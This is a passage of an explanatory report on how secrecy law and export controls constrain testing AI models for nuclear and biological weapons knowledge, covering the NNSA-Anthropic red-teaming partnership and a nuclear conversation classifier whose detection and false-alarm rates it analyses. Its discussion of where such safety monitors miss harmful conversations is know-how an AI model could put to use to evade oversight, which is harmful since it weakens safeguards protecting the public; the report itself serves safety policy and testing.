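A private chatbot conversation doesn't seem to count as open literature under the wording of the rule, but this makes little practical difference. A specialist's correction that conveyed Restricted Data could still be an unlawful disclosure, because the offence applies to private conversations as well as publications.

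Cleared scientists can still be of some use to the company. They can discuss unclassified physics, point to official publications that list what the government has declassified, and explain how to request a formal review.

### An invented case

Suppose a tester at an AI company, who has no security clearance, asks a model nuclear questions and receives three pages of detailed, confident text. She knows a weapons designer who recently retired from a national laboratory and still has his clearance, and she wants him to grade the answer.

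She can stop the session, restrict access to the text and tell the company's lawyers and security staff. She should not ask the model follow-up questions to see whether the answer improves, give it to another model for a second opinion, or email it to the designer. The Energy Department's rules require anyone who generates material that may contain Restricted Data to protect it at the highest level it might need until someone has reviewed it. An ordinary company has no approved safe or computer for this, but it can limit the number of copies and ask the Office of Classification how to deliver the text securely.

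The designer can tell her that he may not comment and whom to contact, but he can't grade the answer or reassure her that it is harmless. If she has already sent him the text, he must submit it for official review. He could grade the answer if the Department assigned him the task, but he would work on approved premises and his notes would stay there.

The Department would normally have a trained classifier compare the text with the guides for his or her field. If no guide covers the subject, the question goes to the director of the Office of Classification. The director has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance applies, and must report on new information within 90 days of receiving it. Agencies must treat the material as at least Secret in the meantime. These deadlines apply to government agencies, so a private company can't count on them. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of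 Energy can classify information that a private party generated without a government contract. The decision must be in writing, and the Department must then publish a notice, which can omit the details.

If a model's answer turns out to be classified, every copy becomes a security problem. Organisations that handle secrets call this a spill. They usually disconnect the affected machines, trace who saw the text and where it went, and then clean or destroy the storage under the direction of security officials. They may also ask anyone who read it to sign a promise not to repeat it. Deleting everything immediately would be a mistake, because it can destroy the record of where copies went and still leave some in backups.

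An AI company could have many copies of a model's answer that contains classified information. The text might be in the chat log, a safety-monitoring system, a spreadsheet of scores and a contractor's laptop. Worse, an automated process might already have added it to the data for training the next model. Even if the company removed it from all of these, the original model could still produce the answer again.

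Officials' power to compel a company without a government contract is less clear. They would probably first ask it to cooperate, and could go to court if it refused. Either step would suggest to everyone involved that some of the model's output was correct.

### Can a private model produce Restricted Data?

The argument that a model's answer can be Restricted Data starts with the definition, which covers all data on the listed subjects, whatever their origin. A model's answer is data, and the Energy Department's rules expressly provide for Restricted Data that private companies generate. It also doesn't matter that the facts were already public, because a leak doesn't declassify anything and public facts can become secret when combined. On this reasoning, an accurate enough answer about weapon design could be Restricted Data even if the model learned everything from the open internet.

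The Department's procedure requires the Secretary to decide in writing to classify private information, and it is unclear why this is necessary if the information is secret from the moment it exists. The decision might confirm a status the information already had, or the information might become Restricted Data only once the Secretary has acted. The statutory wording favours the first reading, but the procedure fits the second rather better, so a company that receives a worrying answer can't be sure which applies.

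Wrong answers are another difficulty. A fluent but useless bomb design concerns the design of atomic weapons, but releasing it would hardly create the "undue risk" that the Department's rules require for classification. A company without cleared staff may not be able to tell a useless design from a good one.

Two episodes from the 1960s and 1970s tested whether people could work out nuclear secrets from public sources. The first was the Nth Country Experiment. In 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California asked young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive using only unclassified information. The laboratory's specialists supplied estimated results for experiments the physicists proposed. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, the physicists had a design for an implosion weapon that the laboratory's experts evidently considered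 credible.

The government has released only a heavily redacted version of the experiment's summary report. The physicists started from public sources, but officials still treated what they produced as secret. The born-secret idea would apply to a model in the same way. The experiment also means that a good nuclear answer from a model doesn't prove that classified documents leaked into its training data. It is less useful as evidence of what an ordinary chatbot user could do, because the participants were trained physicists working for a weapons laboratory, received feedback on their proposed experiments, and never had to obtain plutonium or build anything.

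The second episode, *United States v. Progressive*, was a legal test. In 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, based on public sources and interviews, about how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent the draft to the Energy Department to check its accuracy, roughly as a company does when it asks a government specialist to grade an answer. The Department objected to publication, and the government sued.

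In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson use the case as their main guide to how courts might treat AI models. The government's argument was essentially about compilation. It said the article brought together concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster. He issued a preliminary injunction, an order that stopped publication while the case continued.

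That September, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped the case before a final ruling, and the magazine printed the article in November. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that the Supreme Court therefore never got to decide whether "born secret" is compatible with the constitutional right to free speech. By suing, the government had also revealed that Morland was at least partly right.

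Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" that courts would hold a model liable for communicating Restricted Data, even if it had only synthesised public sources. That estimate looks too high. A model can't be a defendant, so a prosecutor would have to prove intent or reason to believe against the company or one of its employees. Zhang and Henderson argue that Warren more or less inferred the reason to believe from the danger of the article itself, and that AI companies' public warnings about weapons risks are further evidence. But Warren was deciding whether to stop publication temporarily, not whether to convict anyone, and other courts need not follow him. A company could also argue that it issued the warnings and ran the tests to prevent harm.

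An injunction seems more plausible than a conviction. Zhang and Henderson note that the Attorney General can ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the Atomic Energy Act, and that the Energy Department can subpoena a model's answers and examine them. Officials could use both powers before anyone is harmed.

The company's best defence against an injunction would be free speech. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a language model, because the model is a tool for human expression. An order that stops publication in advance is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher are writing mainly about proposals to classify AI research, but the same test would apply here. The government could meet that test more easily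 for a workable weapon design than for a general explanation, although *The Progressive* could have drawn the same distinction in defending its article.

Free speech law may protect a model less than it protects the model's answers. Mark and Scher think that courts would probably not treat a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as speech. Zhang and Henderson argue that if users can extract nuclear secrets from a freely downloadable model, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data. If a company runs the model on its own servers and can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data. No court has ruled on these questions. The difference between downloadable and hosted models still matters for testing, because a company can add a filter to its own service the next day but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

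### What lawful access requires

A company that wants to discuss Restricted Data freely with a specialist must meet several conditions, one of which is having a government sponsor. The sponsor is usually an agency that has given the company a contract requiring access to classified information. Neither an individual nor a company can apply for a clearance just because it would be useful.

Each employee then needs a personal clearance. The employee gives the government a detailed history, investigators check it, and officials decide whether the person is trustworthy. The Energy Department has its own clearances for nuclear information, called L and Q. Q is the higher and involves the same kind of background investigation as a Top Secret clearance. Clearances are normally available only to American citizens, which excludes many of the people who build AI models.

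The company also needs a facility clearance. Officials review its ownership, including foreign investors who might influence it, and clear its most senior managers. It then needs an approved room and approved computers, separate from its ordinary network. This is particularly difficult for an AI company, because its largest models run on thousands of chips in data centres that it may not own. In the partnership described in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the model was used in a top-secret environment instead.

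Even inside the approved room, people need a work reason to see classified information. Someone with a Q clearance for work on reactor fuel has no automatic right to see weapon designs.

In early 2025, the Defense Department agency that runs most background investigations took about eight months on average to process a Top Secret case. That figure is too old to use as an estimate for late 2026, and it doesn't include the time needed to find a sponsor, clear the facility or build the room. A company starting from nothing would be wise to allow more than a year. At the rate Anthropic released models in 2026, a company would finish several rounds of testing before a new applicant could see classified information.

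The Energy Department can give private companies permits to see some Restricted Data, mainly for work on nuclear energy. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (1976), those permits don't cover Top Secret information or anything about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons.

### How British law differs

British law depends more on who holds a secret and what harm disclosing it would cause. The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies mainly to government employees, including UK AISI's staff, and to contractors. It can also cover people who receive a leaked secret and pass it on. The National Security Act 2023 deals with people who obtain or disclose protected information for a foreign power.

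Some British nuclear offences also apply to private individuals. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 makes it a crime to disclose information that might endanger the security of a nuclear site or nuclear material, if the person intends that result or is reckless about it. Separate regulations restrict the disclosure of uranium enrichment technology. These rules are narrower than the American definition, which covers weapon design as a whole.

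An American company couldn't avoid American restrictions by hiring a retired British weapons designer. The designer would still have a duty of secrecy to the British government. The Energy Department's rules also keep nuclear secrets about British programmes in the Restricted Data system, while allowing information about most other foreign programmes to move to a separate category.

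## How a company tests nuclear knowledge it may not see

A company without security clearances can have the government check its model's nuclear answers and keep the details to itself. Anthropic has had this arrangement with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) since 2024. Cleared government staff question the model and tell the company only what they are allowed to share. Anthropic and the NNSA used this work to build a filter for nuclear conversations. The filter's published scores are high, but they come from a small test with invented prompts and don't measure how much the model knows about weapons.

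### A year of testing in a secure environment

Anthropic says NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories began their first evaluation of a Claude model in April 2024, in a Top Secret environment. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the company dates the formal partnership to February 2024, so the agreement may have come two months before the testing.

NNSA first tested Claude 3 Sonnet. By November 2024, Axios reported, the agency could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under a pilot programme that ran until February 2025. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing company, to prepare Claude for government use.

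Moving the model into the secure environment avoids much of the trouble of moving its answers there. Specialists can compare an answer with classified material and write frank notes on it. If the model produces something secret, the text is already on a government-approved system instead of in a company's chat logs. Most of Anthropic's staff need no clearance because they never see the detailed results.

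The tests could help Anthropic design safeguards, but they came too late to inform its decisions to release Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first had been on sale since March 2024 and the second since June, so the public was using both while NNSA tested them. Anthropic released their successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the month the pilot was due to end.

Anthropic did not publish the findings. It told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

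### Turning secret findings into a list that Anthropic could read

After about a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic started work on a safeguard. According to Anthropic, NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation may be about developing nuclear weapons and not about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it, and the rest of the work depended on this. A list of what worries weapons specialists is the kind of collection that officials could classify by compilation.

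Anthropic's staff then used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. This one labels conversations as concerning or benign as they happen, much as a spam filter sorts email.

NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic refined the classifier in response, and they repeated the process.

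This works despite the secrecy because the classifier only has to identify what somebody is asking for, not check whether Claude's answer is correct. An NNSA specialist can agree that a question is concerning without confirming any technical claim, which fits the "no comment" rule much more easily than grading answers would.

### What the test figures imply

In the test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and labelled the other 5.2% benign. It raised no false alarms on the benign prompts, and 96.2% of its labels overall were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) originally described the 5.2% as benign conversations labelled harmful, but later carried a correction.

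The three figures imply roughly what share of the test prompts was harmful. If there were no false alarms, every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the misses were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all the prompts. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives 0.73, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful. A set of 300 would then contain about 219 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and 81 benign ones.

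Eighty-one prompts are too few to support Anthropic's inference that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. If the classifier wrongly flags a fraction *p* of all benign prompts, the chance that it flags none of 81 is (1 − *p*)^81, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.6%. So at 95% confidence, the test can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%.

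The detection rate is more certain because it is based on more prompts. The same sort of calculation puts it between about 91% and 97% for prompts like those in the test.

Both calculations treat the prompts as independent. If many were variations on the same few NNSA examples, the test contained less information than its size suggests. Axios also reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts for training as well as testing. Any overlap between the two sets would inflate the scores.

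A larger problem is that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas almost all real nuclear conversations are presumably innocent. The true share of harmful conversations is not public. If, for illustration, it were one in 1,000, a million nuclear conversations would include 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 benign ones. This example also assumes that the classifier detects 94.8% of the harmful ones.

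| Assumed false-alarm rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Benign conversations flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 948 | 999 | 49% |
| 1% | 948 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 3.6% | 948 | 35,964 | 3% |

If the false-alarm rate were 1%, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in a test of this size, more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. If harmful conversations were also ten times rarer, more than 99 in 100 flags would be wrong.

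The classifier could still be very useful. In the middle row of the table, someone would have to review about 11,000 conversations instead of a million. But a company that automatically suspended users after one flag would mostly suspend students, engineers and people interested in the news.

The overall accuracy of 96.2% is the least informative of the three figures because it depends so heavily on what share of the conversations should be flagged. On the imaginary million conversations, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

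### What happened with real conversations

Anthropic first used the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. It says that real conversations were more complex and surprising than the invented ones, but that the classifier still performed well. Its account does not include a detection or false-alarm rate for real use.

It did describe some false alarms. After events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons back into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic also uses a system that reviews several flagged conversations together, which it calls hierarchical summarisation. With the extra context, this system correctly identified the conversations as harmless.

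A second step like this could make up for a fairly high false-alarm rate. If it removed 90% of the false alarms in the 1% row and kept every flag on a harmful conversation, about half of the remaining flags would be correct.

There is also some evidence that the classifier works as intended. Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts during routine tests, and the classifier flagged them. This is more convincing than a demonstration because nobody had arranged it as a trial of the classifier. But prompts written to be concerning are probably easier to recognise than most real attempts at misuse.

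Misses are much harder to count than false alarms. Staff find false alarms whenever they review flagged conversations, but to find misses they would have to read unflagged ones. In the example with a 1% false-alarm rate, only about one unflagged conversation in 19,000 would be harmful, so Anthropic could read thousands of unflagged conversations, find no harmful ones, and still know little about its detection rate.

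### What the company learns and what it doesn't

Under this arrangement, NNSA knows how good Claude's answers to weapons questions were in its tests, but doesn't see what users ask. Anthropic can see that, but can't tell which answers would really help a weapons programme. Its staff could work out that a conversation about the news was harmless, but the person best able to judge a long technical conversation about metallurgy might be a weapons designer who isn't allowed to see it.

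In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic wrote that it ran no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and did not publish the results of NNSA's tests. To protect sensitive nuclear information, NNSA gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance. The Claude Opus 4.6 card covers these risks in less than a page.

High-level guidance can be enough for some decisions. If NNSA told Anthropic that a new model was clearly more worrying than the last, the company could strengthen its filters or delay the release without knowing what made the model more worrying. It would have more trouble deciding how much to strengthen the filters. A higher score could mean that the model had become better at general physics or that it had worked out a specific government secret, and these would call for different responses. Anthropic also could not check NNSA's grading or find out whether a second specialist would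 have agreed with it.

Outsiders know even less, so the public has to trust both the company and the agency on nuclear results. Critics could at least argue about OpenAI's pass marks for biology, because the company published them. One advantage NNSA has over most outside evaluators is that it doesn't rely on AI companies for its income.

Anthropic could disclose more without giving away secrets. It could say which models NNSA had tested, whether the tests took place before release, and whether NNSA had the helpful-only version. Readers could then judge how much assurance "tested by NNSA" provides, and it's hard to see how these details would help anyone design a weapon.

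### The dispute between Anthropic and the government

A voluntary partnership can also end for reasons unrelated to testing. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Most agencies had to stop immediately, while the Pentagon had six months, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*.

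The order affected the Energy Department, which includes NNSA. Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which has nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). In March, an NNSA spokesperson said the Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

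It is unclear how that review ended or whether NNSA still tests Claude. Some government testing did continue. AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes an exercise with US intelligence agencies, but that was about computer security. Anthropic's statement on its work with the Energy Department listed developing the classifier among "past projects", which may only mean that the two sides had finished building it.

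Anthropic can keep running the classifier without the government's help. But the indicators would slowly go out of date, and nobody at the company could fully replace NNSA's judgement of a new model.

NNSA now has computers better suited to this testing, if it continues or extends to other companies. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment for Secret Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that it is the first cloud with agency-wide authorisation to process this type of data. Its stated purpose is to support the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme for using AI in science. Testers could perhaps use it too, instead of preparing a new environment for each model. It may not suit every test, because the Top Secret environment that Anthropic described in 2024 has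 a higher classification level.

### Studying theft and sabotage instead of weapon design

Another way to deal with nuclear secrecy is to ask questions that involve fewer secrets. The Frontier Model Forum tried this in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research and training organisation. The Forum funded the work, which included virtual meetings in July and October between AI developers and nuclear security experts, and separate consultations with other specialists.

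Case Lackner and Kara (2025) give the reasoning in their report on the project, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*. They think a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state group. Such a group might be able to make a crude device from public information, but it would first need nuclear material. An attacker could also release radiation by sabotaging a nuclear power station. In both cases the attacker has to defeat the security of a particular site, so developers can study whether AI helps with that without discussing weapon design.

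Case Lackner and Kara divide an attack into choosing a target, planning and acquiring skills, and carrying it out. The experts they consulted expected AI to help most before the attack itself. A great deal of information about civilian nuclear sites is public, but it is scattered and too technical for most people to interpret. A model could gather it and draw conclusions. Some of the experts weren't sure how much the newest models add, because older software can also search large amounts of data.

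The approach is better suited to assessing the risk of terrorism than the spread of weapons to more countries. A government with its own reactors or enrichment plants may already have material, or a way to produce it, and lack only the design knowledge. Judge Warren worried about this kind of reader in the *Progressive* case. The project also left out sites that hold strong radioactive sources but no nuclear material, so it covers little of the risk from dirty bombs. NNSA's indicators, by contrast, are meant to detect weapons development by anyone.

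The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (January 2026) acknowledged that progress on nuclear risks is difficult without extensive expertise and highly classified information, but said the problem "can be effectively avoided" by concentrating on the security of materials and facilities.

Two pages later, the Forum undercut this claim by saying that much of the critical information about security procedures, weaknesses at facilities and possible attacks is sensitive or classified, depending on the country and the site. It called this a significant barrier for AI companies. Without realistic information, they can't easily design good tests or decide what score should count as dangerous.

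The second statement is closer to the truth, although the change of subject helps somewhat. Much of the security information about American nuclear power stations, for example, is classed as Safeguards Information, which people can see if they pass a background check and need it for their work, not necessarily with a security clearance. Information about stores of weapons-usable material is more likely to be classified. A company could therefore expect to test a model's knowledge of power station sabotage more thoroughly than its knowledge of material theft, even though the Vienna project treated both as top priorities.

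Grading would remain a problem in either case. Suppose a model reads hundreds of public documents about a real nuclear power plant and infers where the plant's security is weakest. The people who know whether the inference is right work for the plant or its regulator, and they could not safely confirm it, just as a weapons designer could not safely correct a chatbot's answer.

Testers could invent a facility, write all the documents about it and plant the weaknesses themselves. They would know the right answers without using anyone's secrets. Trainers in nuclear security already use imaginary sites in exercises. The Forum has listed tests that need no sensitive or classified information among its possible future projects, and an invented site would be one way to create such tests. The results would depend on how closely the invented site resembled a real one, and someone with access to real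 security plans would have to judge that.

Filters are also harder to design for this kind of misuse. The Forum notes that little specifically nuclear knowledge would be dangerous apart from the threat to a site's security. A question about alarms or industrial control equipment could be about a reactor or a chocolate factory. NNSA could produce a useful list of indicators partly because weapons development involves subjects that few other people ask about.

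Case Lackner and Kara conclude that most of the responsibility will fall on regulators and the people who run nuclear sites, because they can improve security against every model, including downloadable ones whose safeguards users can remove. They also recommend regular, informal meetings with AI developers where nobody is quoted by name, so that both sides can share sensitive information. These meetings would probably be worthwhile, but they can't include classified information unless everyone present has clearance, and the recommendation suggests that public information isn't enough.

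### Whether other developers have followed

Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar safeguards with NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the classifier, but no other developer appears to have announced using it. The Forum's January 2026 update mentioned classifiers as a possible safeguard but named no company that had adopted Anthropic's. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page has the same rule about expert review as its biology page, so companies may have shared more with one another than the public can see.

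OpenAI initially had no access to classified information or Restricted Data and so couldn't assess certain steps in weapons development, according to its system card for o3-mini, a model it released in January 2025. It wrote there that a comprehensive assessment would require collaboration with the Energy Department. That same month, OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on a supercomputer at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. This gave people who could judge the model's nuclear answers access to it, but scientists who use a model for their own research aren't necessarily testing it for OpenAI.

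Copying the classifier may be harder than the spokesperson suggested. Another company would need permission to use the indicators and some way to check the results on its own users' conversations, which may differ from users' conversations with Claude. Unless NNSA also tested that company's models, the company would have a filter for nuclear questions without knowing how dangerous its models' answers would be if unfiltered.

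## Export controls on test material and foreign specialists

Sharing test material can be unlawful even if it is unclassified. American export controls cover some technical information as well as goods. They apply even when a foreign national receives that information inside the United States, so a company can violate them during a meeting at its own office.

The controls should seldom stop a British or Canadian specialist from reviewing ordinary biological test results. They are a bigger obstacle when the results concern an agent altered for use as a weapon, or when the specialist comes from a country outside the main Western arrangements.

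### When a conversation counts as an export

According to *Deemed exports*, by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States. BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. *Key Definitions*, Boston College's guide for its researchers, lists demonstrations and oral briefings as ways a release can happen, so reading out a model's answer in a meeting could count as a release.

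US persons are US citizens, permanent residents, people with refugee or asylum status, and companies incorporated in the United States. Everyone else is a foreign person. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports*, this includes foreign companies and government agencies. A virologist on a temporary work visa is therefore a foreign person, and so is the UK AI Security Institute, even when an American company has invited it to test a model.

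Most of the rules are in two sets of regulations, which treat nationality differently. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a release to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), it counts as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency.

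Showing controlled information to a scientist who grew up in China and is now only a Canadian citizen is an export to Canada under the EAR, but to both Canada and China under the ITAR. The State Department, which runs the ITAR, normally refuses to license exports to China, so the Chinese citizenship she gave up years ago could keep her out of a test.

Employers have to consider export controls before a foreign researcher starts work. The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* explains that an employer petitioning for certain work visas must certify whether it will need a licence to release controlled technology to the researcher. This is difficult for an AI company, which may not know what information its staff will be able to get from its next model.

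### What each set of rules covers

The EAR control "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item on the Commerce Department's list. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of proprietary information about producing the Nipah virus or the toxin ricin. The article, written by three lawyers, is the fullest public account of how these rules affect AI testing.

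Whether such information needs a licence depends on where it is going, and the rules have changed. The Federal Register's *Revisions and Clarifications to the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) announced a licence requirement for sending listed pathogens and toxins even to Canada. Until December 2023, the listed pathogens, toxins and related technology needed a licence for every destination, including the other members of the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate their controls on chemical and biological exports (Federal Register, 2023). Certain biological technology can now go to members without a licence. A company still has to check the exact entry on the list, because the United States controls some items that the Australia Group doesn't.

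The ITAR cover military items and the "technical data" needed to design, make or operate them. In biology, this means agents specifically developed or modified to cause more casualties, degrade equipment or damage crops, according to wording quoted in Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Export Controlled Materials*. A naturally occurring pathogen usually falls under the EAR, while a version modified as a weapon falls under the ITAR.

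Weapons tests are likely to cross that line because testers ask about modifications. In a conversation like the one that alarmed David Relman, the advice on treatment resistance might count as technology under the EAR, and the attack plan as technical data under the ITAR. The tester would have no warning when the conversation moved from one to the other, and a lawyer might need hours to identify where it did.

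The Energy Department also controls unclassified help to foreign nuclear programmes, including help given to foreign nationals in the United States. Its rules, known as Part 810 after their place in the Code of Federal Regulations, cover reactors, fuel, enrichment and reprocessing. Most information about weapon design is outside Part 810 because it is Restricted Data.

Part 810 gives a general authorisation to share ordinary reactor technology with listed countries, including Canada and the United Kingdom. Enrichment and reprocessing need a specific authorisation for every country because they can produce material for a bomb. The Energy Department consults other agencies before granting one, and the process has often taken many months. Testers are more likely to ask about enrichment than about the efficiency of a power station, so the general authorisation may not help them much.

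### Why private test results are rarely "published"

All these rules leave out information that is already public. The EAR exclude unclassified technology that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example through open subscriptions, libraries or unlimited distribution at a conference, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Published*. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* adds published patents and university courses listed in a catalogue. The ITAR's exclusion for the "public domain" is narrower and depends on particular channels, such as bookshops, libraries and university research that is ordinarily published.

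An answer that only repeats a textbook should be outside both sets of controls. Answers that contain new information are harder to classify. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that models can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, or go beyond those facts. It also argues that an answer to one user isn't a publication, even if anyone could have asked the same question.

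Test results are even less likely to qualify for the EAR exclusion, because companies keep them confidential to avoid creating information hazards. As the exclusion is worded, a company could take a dangerous answer outside the EAR by posting it online, but might need a licence to show the same answer to one trusted virologist.

University scientists have an additional exclusion for fundamental research, meaning research they are free to publish. According to guidance from the University of California, they lose the exclusion if they accept restrictions on publication or on the participation of foreign nationals, and they may need a licence if they sign a confidentiality agreement covering controlled information. AI companies commonly ask outside testers to sign confidentiality agreements. A professor who signs one may therefore need a licence to show a foreign postdoctoral researcher a chatbot's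 comments on her experiments, even if she can discuss the experiments themselves with him freely.

### Three specialists and one set of results

Suppose an American team in San Francisco has finished a round of biological tests and wants three outside specialists to review the results. One is Canadian, one is British, and one is from South Africa, which is not a member of the Australia Group. All three are in the United States on temporary visas, and none has ever held another nationality.

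The team has sorted the results into three folders. The first, which everyone can see, contains scores and answers that repeat published papers. The second contains unpublished details about producing a listed pathogen. The third covers how someone might alter an agent to cause more casualties.

| Specialist | Unpublished production details (EAR) | Agent altered as a weapon (ITAR) | Part 810 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
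| Canadian | Usually no licence | State Department authorisation | Does not apply to biology |
| Briton | Usually no licence | State Department authorisation | Does not apply to biology |
| South African | Commerce Department licence, unless an exception applies | State Department authorisation | Does not apply to biology |

Being from an allied country helps the Canadian and the Briton only with the second folder. The ITAR exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents.

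If the folders were about enriching uranium instead, the team would need specific authorisation from the Energy Department for all three. If they were about ordinary reactors, the general authorisation would cover the Canadian and the Briton, and the team would have to check whether South Africa was on the Department's list.

A first authorisation from either Commerce or State can take a month or more, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. The South African specialist needs one from each agency, and they apply different criteria. The team could apply to both at once, but if it waited until the start of a three-week test, the test would be over before he could open the second folder.

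Companies can avoid much of this delay by planning ahead. Both agencies can issue multi-year authorisations that let a company make repeated transfers of specified information to named people. An authorisation issued at the start of 2026 could have covered the same specialist for every Claude model that Anthropic assessed that year. It would not cover his replacement if he fell ill, and it might not cover a subject that nobody expected to appear in the model's answers.

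An EAR exception called GOV covers transfers to a foreign ministry or agency that is working with the United States or an ally on biodefence or on preventing the spread of weapons, provided the information is for official use. A government testing institute might qualify, but the South African, as a private consultant, would not.

While he waits, the South African can still write test questions from his own knowledge, because this sends information only to the company. He shouldn't run the questions on the model himself, because if its output contained controlled information, the company could be responsible for an unlicensed export to South Africa.

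The answers would be much the same if the Briton were working in London, except that sending her the folder would be an ordinary export. If her employer then passed controlled American technology to a colleague of a third nationality, that could be a "deemed re-export", which may need its own American licence.

### The ban on helping weapons programmes

Another part of the EAR applies even if every tester is American and nobody shares anything. *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), prohibits US persons from supporting the design, development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world without a licence. Support includes any contract, service or employment that the US person knows "may assist or benefit" such work. A similar ban covers nuclear explosive devices in most countries. CSET,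 a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics* that "US persons" includes companies as well as people.

The ban used to be narrower. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it applied only if the person knew that the work "will directly assist" a weapons programme. *Don't Forget Expansion Under US Export Controls of Restrictions on US Persons* (2024), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, dates the expansion to March 2021.

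A tester who gets a model to explain how to modify a pathogen for use as a weapon could read the current wording to mean that she has assisted in designing one. Bloomfield and colleagues say she has not, because testing a system is fundamentally different from developing a weapon, and a good-faith attempt to prevent misuse should not count as assistance. They want BIS to say so explicitly, since researchers who fear prison may avoid legitimate work.

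Their reading is probably right, because the ban concerns support for weapons work and nobody in an ordinary test is trying to make a weapon. The hardest case would be a test in which the model produced a detailed and original design. Design is a prohibited activity, and the wording refers to what people know and doesn't mention their motives. Even then, a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that Congress and BIS meant to punish people for checking a safety system, which seems unlikely.

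If the ban applied, the tester could not use a licence exception, and BIS would refuse a licence for any support that would make a material contribution to a weapon. The section refers to the exclusion for published information, but in connection with its rules on computer chips. As of August 2026, the section contained no exemption for AI testing and had last been amended in January 2025.

### Do the controls make testing worse?

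Bloomfield and colleagues argue that rules meant to prevent biological weapons may be making them more likely. Their reasoning has six steps:

1. Companies need thorough tests to find dangerous biological capabilities before they release a model.
2. Many of the best specialists are foreign nationals.
3. Showing them test material can require a licence.
4. A licence can take a month or more, but competition leaves companies only weeks for testing.
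5. Some companies will therefore exclude foreign specialists, test less or break the law.
6. Poorer testing makes it more likely that a company will release a dangerous model without realising it.

A hurried test can miss things, and companies plausibly need foreign specialists because there are so few suitable people. But the article's main example is a paper in *Science* about weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders, whose authors worked at institutions in the United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Scientists aren't necessarily citizens of the country where they work. Swiss and British authors would also usually need no EAR licence for biological technology, because both countries are in the Australia Group.

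That is the most serious problem with the argument as a general account of testing. The paper acknowledges that the Australia Group provision may be enough for companies whose foreign staff come mainly from member countries. Those companies need a licence mostly for ITAR material.

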